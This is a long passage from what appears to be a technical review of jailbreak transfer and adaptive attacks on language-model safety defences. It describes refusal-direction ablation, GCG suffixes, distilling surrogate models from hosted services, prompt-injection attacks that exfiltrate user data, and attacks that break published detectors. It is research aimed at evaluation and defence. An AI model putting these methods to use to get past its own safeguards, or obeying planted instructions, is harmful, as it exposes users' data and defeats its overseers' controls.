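The result, **v**, is the refusal direction at that layer. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that in 13 open chat models, adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it disabled refusal of harmful ones while preserving general capabilities. GCG suffixes also weakened the activations' component along this direction, so they had much the same effect as editing the model's internals.

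Ball and colleagues used the direction to define three quantities. Let **a** be the activation at the end of a harmful prompt and **a′** the activation at the end of the same prompt with a suffix added.

- Refusal connectivity, **a**·**v**, measures how strongly the prompt activates the refusal direction on its own.
- Suffix push, **a**·**v** − **a′**·**v**, is the amount by which the suffix reduces that value.
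- Orthogonal shift is the distance that the suffix moves the activation at right angles to **v**.

The orthogonal shift requires a projection. The part of an activation that lies along **v** is

$$\mathbf p(\mathbf a)=\frac{\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf v}{\lVert\mathbf v\rVert^2}\,\mathbf v,$$

and the shift is the length of the difference between **a′** − **p**(**a′**) and **a** − **p**(**a**).

Suppose activations have only two coordinates (Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048). The harmful prompts average (5, 5) and the harmless ones (2, 1), so **v** = (3, 4), with length 5. A harmful prompt at (7, 1) has a refusal connectivity of 7 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 25. Its projection onto **v** is 25/25 × (3, 4) = (3, 4). Subtracting the projection leaves (4, −3), which is at right angles to **v**.

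One suffix moves the activation to (8, −6), where the connectivity is zero, so the push is 25. The projection is also zero, so the whole activation is at right angles to **v**. The orthogonal shift is therefore the length of (8, −6) − (4, −3) = (4, −3), which is 5. Another suffix moves the activation to (11, −2), where the connectivity is still 25, so the push is zero, although the orthogonal shift is again 5. If refusal depends only on **v**, the first suffix should work and the second should fail.

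### Which suffixes transfer between prompts

Ball and colleagues tested these predictions on their 990,000 combinations of prompt and GCG suffix for each of four models. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the odds of success from the three quantities and their pairwise products, again with a separate baseline for each prompt and each suffix. The coefficients below are changes in the log odds of success when a quantity rises by one standard deviation. Asterisks mark values that are not statistically significant.

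| | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen | Qwen to Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18* | −1.26 | −1.64* |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 | −0.99* |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.59* |
| Variation explained by these features | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% | 35% | 4% |

Suffix push has the largest coefficient within every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity has a larger one. For a prompt and suffix with average values on all three features, the fitted probability of success on Qwen is 2.9%, and raising suffix push by one standard deviation increases it to 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same change increases it only from 0.14% to 0.41%.

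When Ball and colleagues added the similarity between requests to the regression, its coefficients were only 0.25, −0.05, 0.62 and 0.25, in the order of the table.

The last two columns cover transfer between models and use only 9,900 pairs each. The pattern from Llama 3.2 to Qwen resembles the one within Qwen. No result is significant from Qwen to Llama 3.2, probably because so few suffixes succeeded. The evidence that the refusal direction explains transfer between models therefore comes only from attacks transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen.

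Refusal connectivity and suffix push are also hard to interpret separately. When Ball and colleagues tested each quantity alone, connectivity had a significant effect only on Vicuna. In the joint regression, it also mattered for Qwen and Llama 2. This may be because, for a given push, a prompt that starts with higher connectivity has a stronger refusal signal after the attack. For example, a push of 20 reduces a connectivity of 25 to 5 and a connectivity of 30 to 10.

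A more serious limitation is that Ball and colleagues calculate the push separately for each pair, just before the model begins its response. By then the model has already processed the suffix, so a large push may mainly indicate that it is about to comply. The regression identifies an internal change that accompanies success, but it does not explain why one suffix causes that change on many prompts and another doesn't. *SALSA* (2026) describes a possible explanation from earlier research, which is that the most universal suffixes are those that most strongly dominate what the model computes at the last few positions before its response, where the fixed markers of the chat format appear.

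### Small effects from interventions

A correlation between push and success doesn't show that push causes success, so Ball and colleagues also ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they had Vicuna rephrase each prompt ten times. Attacks succeeded slightly less often on rephrasings with higher refusal connectivity. The correlations were −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, which correspond to about 0.6% and 3% of the variation.

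For the second, they changed GCG's search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push or a larger orthogonal shift, and tried six strengths of each change. The best setting for push raised the ASR from 1.38% to 2.14%, or 303 more successes in 40,000 pairs. The best setting for the orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%, or from 29 to 53 successes in 2,000. The strongest settings reduced success in both experiments.

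The relative gains are large, but almost all pairs still failed. The push result is more convincing, because four of the six settings beat the ordinary search. The other result comes from only 100 suffixes per setting, so a few unusually good ones could account for the 24 extra successes. Both totals also include the pairs that match a suffix with its own prompt. These are only 5% of the pairs, but with success rates this low they could account for many of the successes. Part of the gain may therefore come from stronger direct attacks rather than better transfer.

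### More than one refusal direction

Later work has found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several directions in the same model that affect refusal independently. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the directions for 11 categories of refusal shared a common core but typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). In the regression above, part of a suffix's effect on these other directions would count as orthogonal shift, which might be why the coefficient for that shift is positive in some models and negative in others.

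A model may also represent harm separately from refusal. *Minionese* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. Subtracting the activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful prompts may mix the two signals, and shifting the model's activations along the resulting direction could weaken either one.

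The third explanation can account for transfer between models only if refusal also works similarly in both. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. It compares how models internally arrange the same refusal-triggering prompts, and finds very similar arrangements in nearly all pairs. This could explain why the same requests are easy or hard to get past different models, but not why a particular suffix works on more than one of them.

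### Similar models and similar weaknesses

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the second explanation on a larger scale in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, later renamed *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and gave these to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength is its average score over the ten answers, and its success is the highest score.

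To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activation at the last token, 80% of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. If *G* and *G′* are the two models' sets of neighbour links, the similarity is

$$\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}.$$

If the models agree on 50 of every 100 neighbours, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The measure works for models of different sizes because it depends only on which prompts are close together.

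Transfer was measured as the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed on the target, averaged over both directions for each pair of models. Transfer was never low between highly similar models, but it was sometimes high between dissimilar ones. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among the six models with at least 14 billion parameters, though these make only 15 pairs.

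In a seminar talk, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose and said similarity might be a proxy for something else. Models from the same family are more similar, but they may also share training data or be distilled from one another. Angell and colleagues chose the 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relation look somewhat stronger than it is. The transfer measure is also limited for security purposes because it measures whether the same prompts rank highly on both models, and it can be near its maximum even if only 1% of prompts succeed on the target.

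### The distillation experiment

If similarity causes transfer, making two models more similar should increase transfer. Angell and colleagues tested this with distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). They used the teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions to train Qwen2.5-7B to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B to imitate Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-14B to imitate Gemma-2-27B.

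The training data also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals. Angell explained in the talk that a student trained without them loses its safety training. But the teacher never received a harmful request, so an attacker could collect its answers from a hosted service without sending anything suspicious.

Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off. For Gemma and Qwen it went from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44. Prompts that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher in all three pairs. The researchers also optimised GCG suffixes on the student before and after distillation, and transfer to the teacher improved for these too. Angell described the gain as marginal in the smallest pair and about 50% or more in the larger ones.

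Angell and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's vulnerabilities. They measure the average success on the teacher of prompts that are strong on the student. But this average can also rise if the student loses weaknesses that the teacher doesn't share. Suppose 100 prompts are strong on the student and 30 of them work on the teacher. If distillation makes the student resist 20 of the other 70, then 30 of the remaining 80 work on the teacher, and the rate rises from 30% to 37.5% without any new weakness in the student.

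Something like this happened with one well-known role-play jailbreak. It worked very well on Qwen2.5-7B and poorly on its teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, and after distillation the student largely resisted it too. The student is still a better surrogate for an attacker if it resists prompts that would fail on the teacher. As evidence about why attacks transfer, though, the experiment shows only that the student's pattern of strengths and weaknesses became more like the teacher's.

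The experiment also lacks a control with an unrelated teacher, which would show whether any fine-tuning of this kind improves transfer. When asked at the talk whether the student had learned its new robustness from the teacher or gained it as a side effect of training, Angell said there was not enough evidence to tell. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, use a design that could help. They alter a teacher's behaviour by different amounts before distilling that teacher on harmless data.

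### When similarity fails to predict transfer

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, found a result much less favourable to the second explanation. They compared GCG transfer with a different measure of model similarity, calculated on harmful prompts. Within model families, more similar models had more transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but across families the correlation was −0.34, meaning that transfer was somewhat lower between more similar models. Three other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

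This doesn't directly contradict Angell and colleagues, who used more kinds of attack and a measure of transfer that depends less on how weak the target is. But attackers usually can't get a close relative of a closed model, so they often need to transfer attacks across model families, where the evidence for similarity is mixed at best.

Wertheizer and colleagues also tried to block transfer by training a model so that its activations on harmful prompts moved away from another model's. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of transferred attacks fell from 36% to 1.1%, which they take as evidence that shared representations let attacks transfer. But when they left out the part of the training that pushes the activations apart, transfer fell to zero, even though the activations remained about twice as similar (0.58 against 0.28). The rest of the training, which includes a term that strengthens the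 refusal direction, was enough to stop these attacks. Separating the activations mainly helped to limit unnecessary refusals, which rose by 32.4 percentage points without it and by 4.1 with it.

### The same function with different internals

Text attacks could also transfer between models with quite different internals, as long as the models respond to text in the same way. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two simple networks. The first turns an input *x* into a representation *φ*(*x*) and outputs *w*·*φ*(*x*). The second uses the representation *Q*⁻¹*φ*(*x*) and the output weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix. The *Q*s cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input has the same effect on both outputs.

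By contrast, an attack that adds *δ* to the representation itself changes the first network's output by *w*·*δ* and the second's by *w*·(*Qδ*). If *w* and *δ* are both (1, 0) and *Q* is a quarter turn, the first change is 1 and the second is 0. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the second change would on average be only about 1.2% as large as the first.

Experiments on language models were consistent with this. Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts, which are sequences of embeddings that need not correspond to real tokens. These prompts hardly ever worked on other models. Text suffixes optimised on two vision-language models did transfer to others, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Transfer seemed stronger when the target used the same underlying language model.

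The result is compatible with that of Angell and colleagues, because rotating all activations leaves every prompt's neighbours unchanged. If *Q* is a rotation, the two networks above would have a similarity of exactly 1. A high score may therefore mean that two models process text alike, for instance because they learned from the same data. According to Wertheizer and colleagues, Zeyu Li, Hung Anh Vu and others found in 2025 that overlap in training data drives both similarity and transfer. That would fit the first explanation, and similarity could then predict transfer without causing it.

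### Models, attacks and judges

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. Ball and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, and the newest model Angell and colleagues tested dates from 2024. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026), smaller models remained vulnerable to suffixes aimed at the refusal direction, but larger ones resisted them when the attacks used limited computing power, the only setting tested. Angell said in the talk that GCG suffixes no longer work well on most models. An explanation of GCG transfer may therefore be of little use for understanding attacks on current systems.

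Transfer also depends on the kind of attack. In the later version of their paper, Angell and colleagues report that role-play prompts transferred far more often than prompts written in cipher. They attribute this to natural language using representations that models share, which also fits the first explanation. A simpler explanation may be that a model that can't decode a cipher can't give a useful harmful answer. Refusal suppression explains GCG suffixes well, but Angell doubted that it also explains role-play attacks.

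Finally, the results depend on automated judges. A person checked 2,000 of the labels in Ball and colleagues' study and agreed with 98.65% of them, disagreeing with 27. That agreement is excellent where successes are common, but less reassuring in the experiments on Llama 3.2, where about 1.4% of pairs succeeded. If all 27 were successes that the judge had missed, about 1.9% of the responses it labelled as failures would be successes. At that rate, it would have missed more successes on Llama 3.2 than it counted. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges make the opposite error and greatly overstate transfer, because they count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success.

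### Choosing source models

Model similarity and attack transfer are most clearly correlated within families. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that a public model's internal representations were enough to predict, with about 75% accuracy or more, which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned version that the predictor had not seen. An evaluator should therefore include a close relative of the target among the source models, such as its base model or another member of its family. A company that fine-tunes a public model should assume that attackers will test their attacks on the original.

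A similarity score is a poor basis for choosing source models from other families. Using sources from several families is safer than using only the highest-scoring one, and the results should be reported separately for each source. If the target is a hosted model, a student distilled from its harmless answers is also worth including, since an attacker could make one. This kind of student has been tested on only three pairs of models, so it should supplement the other sources.

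Transfer depends on the prompts as well as the models. Prompts that succeed in most of ten attempts on the source model are better candidates than ones that succeed only once, because average strength on the source predicted success on other models. A test that uses only GCG suffixes would miss the role-play prompts that transferred best.

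## What transfer attacks and adaptive attacks each show about a defence

A failed attack proves much less about a defence than a successful one does. Suppose a developer adds a defence to a model and then tries several hundred prompts that worked on other models. Even if all of them fail, the developer can't conclude that the defence works.

### Which way the bound runs

Let ASR\* be the success rate of the best attack that the rules of a test permit. Robustness is then 1 − ASR\*, the share of behaviours that withstand even that attack. Nobody can compute ASR\* for a language model, because that would mean searching every permitted text. An evaluator tries a limited set of attacks *A* instead, and

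$$\max_{a\in A}\mathrm{ASR}(a)\le \mathrm{ASR}^{*},\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-\mathrm{ASR}^{*}\le 1-\max_{a\in A}\mathrm{ASR}(a).$$

The strongest attack found gives a lower bound on the achievable success rate and an upper bound on robustness. If it succeeds on 30 of 100 behaviours, at most 70 are safe from all attacks, and the true number could be zero.

Counting a behaviour as broken if any attack breaks it gives a tighter upper bound on how many are safe. Suppose one attack breaks 30 of 100 behaviours and a second breaks 25, including 14 that the first also broke. Together they break 41, so at most 59 are safe, whereas the first attack alone gives a bound of 70. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend this way of counting, which amounts to the best-of-all attack success rate (ASR), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

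An attack can only give an upper bound on a defence's robustness, but papers often call it a lower bound. For example, Limbach and colleagues write in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* that robustness research seeks a lower bound. Carlini and colleagues correctly describe the result of an adaptive attack as an upper bound and reserve the lower bound for mathematical proofs. Such proofs exist for some image classifiers, but they cover only the listed examples and, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), typically only changes too small for a person to notice.

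One failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, because a different attack may succeed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's tests of its Gemini 2.5 model against three automated attacks in the same scenario. One attack never succeeded, one succeeded 59.6% of the time and one 94.6%.

### Transfer as a check on direct attacks

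Evaluators can use transfer attacks to model an attacker who can't access the target model while developing the attack. These attacks also take little effort to run and are repeatable, since an evaluator can prepare one set of prompts and send it to every new version of a model. The static attacks in most benchmarks are transfer attacks, because people found them on earlier models.

The third use of transfer attacks is to check attacks optimised directly on the target. Someone with full access to a model can send it any text an outsider could, so the best possible direct attack must do at least as well as the best transferred one. If a transferred attack does better in a test, the direct search missed a stronger attack.

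This rule comes from work on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Such a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker, but the adversarial inputs still exist.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose an input *x* fools a model whenever *x* is at least 3, and the attacker starts at 0. On the undefended model, the loss is (3 − *x*)² when *x* is below 3. Its gradient at 0 is −6, so the attacker can lower the loss by increasing *x*. A defence replaces this loss with a step function that is 1 when *x* is below 3 and 0 otherwise. The gradient at 0 is now zero, so a gradient search never moves and the defence appears to stop the attack completely. But an attacker who runs the search on the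 undefended model reaches 3, and that input also fools the defended model.

Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to confirm that white-box attacks succeed more often than transfer attacks, attacks that use only the model's outputs, and random noise. They also recommend comparing the attacks on each input, because a white-box attack can have a higher average success rate and still miss inputs on which a transfer attack succeeds.

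Comparing a transfer attack with a direct attack can reveal that the direct attack is weak, but it can't prove that the direct attack is strong, because both attacks may be poor or the surrogate may be too unlike the target. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes black-box attacks succeeding where white-box attacks fail as a strong sign of obfuscated gradients. Researchers then began to treat a list of five such signs as a sufficient test, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that the list misses some cases.

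For chat models, the comparison also has to let both attacks use the same inputs. The diffusion model's prompts beat GCG on hardened versions of Llama-3-8B, but GCG can change only the suffix, so the gap doesn't prove that GCG did a poor job of searching for suffixes.

The test of GLM-5.3-Flash by Limbach and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison. The attacker trained on GLM itself succeeded on 34 of 40 behaviours (85.0%), and the one trained on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 37 (92.5%). The difference is small, but the transferred attack succeeded on at least three behaviours where the direct attack failed, so a report based on the direct attack alone would have overstated GLM's robustness.

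Limbach and colleagues suspect that the cause is too few early successes against GLM, which resembles the step function in the example. When almost every attempt scores zero, the scores give little guidance on which direction to search.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

A defence may fail against someone else's adaptive attacks even if its designers tested it with their own. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences, mostly for image classifiers, that their designers had all tested with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

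Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that evaluators of language models have forgotten this lesson. They studied twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using either fixed lists of old attacks or standard algorithms that nobody had adapted to the defence. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best and gave it a large computing budget.

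| Kind of defence | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95%, above 95%, 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
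| Information hidden from the attacker | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95%, every case tested |

The benchmark's own fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the participants together had a 100% success rate, compared with 69% for an automated search. A scenario counted as broken if anyone broke it, so a typical participant would have scored lower. The combined rate still matters to a company whose product is open to the public, because many people can attack it.

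An attack can be adaptive because it uses feedback from the defended system or because its designer knows how the defence works. The results for MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time with a different request and compares the actions from the two runs, give some idea of how much each contributes. The attack succeeded 76% of the time with feedback alone and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defence, so most of its success did not depend on that knowledge.

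The study measures whether a determined attacker can get through, and deliberately ignores how much effort that takes. Some attackers also had information that a real service might not provide. For example, the search against the detectors received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The resulting success rates are little evidence of what an attacker with a few hundred queries and no score could achieve, but they do refute the near-zero figures as claims about the worst case.

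### Old and new triggers against Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared transferred and adaptive attacks on the same defences. In their test, a user asks Gemini 2.0 about a calendar event in which an attacker has planted instructions. The attack succeeds if the model sends the user's passport number to the attacker. The same planted instructions have to work across many conversations that were not used to find them.

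They ran three automated attacks against eight defences in two ways. For the transferred version, they optimised triggers on the undefended model and tried them on the defended one. For the adaptive version, they optimised the triggers on the defended model. The table gives the most successful of the three attacks in each case. Without a defence, each attack succeeded more than 96% of the time.

| Defence | Best transferred trigger | Best adaptive trigger |
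|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting (marking untrusted text) | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning at the end of the prompt | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Model reviews its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that sees the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier that sees the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

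Shi and colleagues stress that the adaptive attack matched or beat the transferred one in 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence. The other eight, where the transferred attack did better, matter just as much for an evaluator. Against the classifier that sees the retrieved text, an evaluator who ran only adaptive attacks would have measured an attack success rate of 14.8%, but triggers made without any knowledge of that classifier reached 68.2%. Averaged over the eight defences, the best transferred trigger succeeded 54.8% of the time and the best adaptive one 55.7%. Taking the better of the two for each defence gives an average of 65.5%, so leaving out either kind of attack would have made the defences look about ten percentage points better.

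Shi and colleagues suspect that the explanation is the same as for image classifiers. The defended model gives the search a noisy or uneven signal, although inputs that break the model still exist. The filter for improbable text is a clear example. Fluent triggers passed it almost every time without being designed to, so the adaptive searches could have done better by ignoring the filter.

The transferred attacks also had a small advantage that a true outsider would lack. Each figure is for the trigger that did best against the defended model, and finding that trigger requires trying several on the model. An attacker with a single attempt would probably do worse.

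Google later trained Gemini 2.5 on triggers from its own attacks. The success rate of 1,799 prompts with triggers that worked on Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Some of that fall was to be expected regardless of the training, because the search had fitted the triggers to Gemini 2.0. New attacks optimised on Gemini 2.5 reached 94.6% in the calendar scenario, down from 100% on Gemini 2.0. The two tests use different tools and private data, so the gap between 18% and 94.6% doesn't measure the effect of adaptation alone. But their success rates on Gemini 2.0 were similar, so the choice of scenario is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

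The training did help in an email scenario, where the best adaptive attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. In the calendar scenario, combining the trained model with the warning at the end of the prompt reduced the success rate of the strongest of the three attacks to 6.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that this warning may suit their simple test too well, and that a real user may sometimes want the model to share private data.

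### How much of the gap is adaptation

When an adaptive attack succeeds more often than a fixed one, it may be bypassing the defence, or it may be a stronger attack that would also do better on an undefended model. Comparing the two attacks' success rates on the undefended model helps to distinguish these explanations.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven existing defences against prompt injection. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack on each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

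These averages come from different test cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks were too resource-intensive to run on that many, so they ran on 40 cases, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. Some of the 20-point gap could therefore come from easier cases. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would have shown whether it does.

A second set of figures in the paper, averaged over all attacks of each kind, suggests that adaptation still matters. Fixed and adaptive attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate against the undefended Qwen model (33.3% and 32.1%), but the results for the defences differed greatly. The table also includes results from *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026), which tested the safety filter Llama Guard 3 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash with HarmBench behaviours. The last column gives the share of successful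 attacks that the defence removed.

| Defence | Attack | Undefended | Defended | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Fixed | 33.3% | 29.1% | 13% |
| Spotlighting | Adaptive | 32.1% | 28.3% | 12% |
| PIGuard | Fixed | 33.3% | 3.3% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Adaptive | 32.1% | 33.8% | None |
| MetaSecAlign | Fixed | 33.3% | 3.5% | 89% |
| MetaSecAlign | Adaptive | 32.1% | 12.5% | 61% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Fixed | 25.6% | 8.2% | 68% |
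| Llama Guard 3 | Adaptive (AutoDAN-Turbo) | 98.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Adaptive (X-Teaming) | 50.0% | 39.9% | 20% |

PIGuard, a detector trained on known injections, stopped nine in ten of the fixed attacks but had no net effect on the adaptive ones. Spotlighting was weak against both kinds. MetaSecAlign kept much of its effect against these six adaptive attacks, although Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% attack success rate against it in their own test.

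Most of the jump from 8.2% to 97.9% with Llama Guard reflects the strength of the attack, which also raised the rate on the undefended model from 25.6% to 98.0%. The last column shows the filter's failure, as its reduction in the rate falls from 68% to almost nothing.

The same study suggests that fixed tests are becoming less informative as models improve. Le and colleagues left two other models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, out of their table of fixed attacks because so few of those attacks succeeded even without a defence. Adaptive attacks still succeeded on 16% to 30% of behaviours against the same undefended models, so a defence still had attacks to prevent.

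Both studies also propose defences and report low success rates for adaptive attacks against them. On Qwen3-4B, six attacks on the defence by He, Wang and colleagues had an average success rate of 2.9%, and the most successful worked in three of 40 cases (7.5%). These results are upper bounds on robustness from the designers' own tests. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed such tests, so outside attempts would add much more confidence than further tests by the same group.

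### The case for fixed tests

Adaptive testing takes a lot of compute. With its standard settings, GCG checks 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce one short suffix. A single attack can still be cheap. For example, Google estimated that a highly successful trigger against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. But an evaluator has to repeat the work for every defence, scenario and new version, whereas an attacker can stop after one success.

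The result also depends on the tester. A weak or hurried tester makes a defence look good, and readers can't tell from the number alone. Defences are therefore hard to compare, and Nasr and colleagues warn readers not to rank the twelve they tested by the published rates. A fixed set of prompts gives every defence the same test, which other people can repeat.

Limbach and colleagues object that the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* need manual work for each defence, enormous computing power and access to proprietary models. They distinguish these adaptive attacks from what they call adapting attacks, which adjust automatically to the target's responses. Their own method is meant to serve as a standard adapting attack, as AutoAttack does for image classifiers. A standard attack would make results easier to compare and give tighter bounds than old prompts do. If Tramèr and colleagues are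 right, people would still need to study each defence individually. Developers could also start training against the standard attack. Carlini and colleagues advise against testing only with attacks used in training, because the defence may have learned to resist only those attacks.

Another argument for fixed tests is that many attackers reuse attacks they find online. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can usefully block unsophisticated attacks, but they give no data on how common these are. The argument is sound for an operator who wants to estimate the number of incidents and knows the mix of attackers. Suppose reused prompts succeed 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 95%. If one attempt in a hundred is adaptive, the overall rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 95% = 2.9%, which is close to the fixed-test figure, but adaptive attacks account for about a third of the successes. If five in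 a hundred are adaptive, the overall rate is 6.7%, and adaptive attacks account for 71% of the successes.

The mix can also change quickly, because once somebody publishes a working adaptive attack, anyone can reuse it as a fixed attack that the old test set doesn't contain. The average rate is also the wrong measure for harms where a single success would be serious.

### When a transfer-only test is enough

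A transfer test is enough to show that a defence is broken. If old prompts still succeed on 40% of behaviours, an adaptive test could only make the result worse, so the developer can start repairs without running one. Transfer tests are also useful as a routine check between versions. A rise in the success rate of a fixed set of prompts is a reason to investigate, but a fall may only mean that the prompts have become outdated, as Google's did.

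A transfer-only test supports a claim of robustness only against attackers who prepare without querying the target and get no more attempts than the test allows. That assumption about the attacker is reasonable for an internal system that outsiders can reach only by planting a document, without seeing the result. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines the related question of whether image defences that fail against white-box attackers can still hold against weaker ones. A particular defence can, as long as its developer claims robustness only against those weaker attackers.

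The test should still assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Security researchers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, and Carlini and colleagues apply it even to black-box attackers, who lack the weights but may have read the paper describing the defence. An outsider who knows that a service uses a public detector can download it and prepare attacks on a surrogate with the same detector attached. A test that uses only prompts optimised on undefended models does not cover this attacker. The source models should therefore include one that is as similar as possible to the defended system and has the same defence.

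Few public chat services meet these conditions, because anyone with an account can send a prompt, read the refusal and try again. Query limits and quick suspensions bring a service closer to the transfer-only case, but the evaluator then has to test these measures too, including what happens when one person opens many accounts. If a model's weights can be downloaded, a transfer-only test can't support a claim of robustness, because every attacker can optimise directly against the model.

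## Judges, thresholds and the number of attempts

Transfer tests and adaptive tests both count successful attacks, and a judge decides which attempts succeeded. This is fairly simple when each prompt on a fixed list states the goal and gets one answer. It is harder when a generative model writes the prompts, because a prompt may stray from the goal and the target may answer a different question. An attacker who sends hundreds of prompts per behaviour also gives the judge hundreds of chances to mistake a failure for a success.

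### Answers to a different question

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests. One attack translated each request into four low-resource languages and translated the answers back into English. When they counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, this attack ranked first, with 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). When the language model Qwen3-30B judged the answers, the attack ranked last, with 4 successes (2.7%). The researchers read 50 final answers from Vicuna-7B and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Other researchers measured a fall in refusals in West African languages, but their result leaves a similar doubt, because a model that does not refuse may still give no useful help.

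*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks that restate a request, split it into parts or rewrite it repeatedly can drift from the original request. Huang and colleagues re-tested 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, and some succeeded far less often than their inventors had reported. They attribute this to models that answered willingly but did not provide what the original request asked for.

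### How often judges are wrong

Many recent studies use StrongREJECT, a scoring scheme that Souly and colleagues published in 2024. The judge decides whether a response is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), and rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

A response with two ratings of 4 scores 0.75, so it counts as a success at a threshold of 0.5 but as a failure at 0.8.

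Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested judges on the output of real attacks. They ran five attacks, including GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests. A fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge flagged every response that scored above 0.5, and people labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses. The labellers assessed whether the model had complied, not whether its instructions would work. Only 1,437 of the flagged responses, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless responses the wrong way round.)

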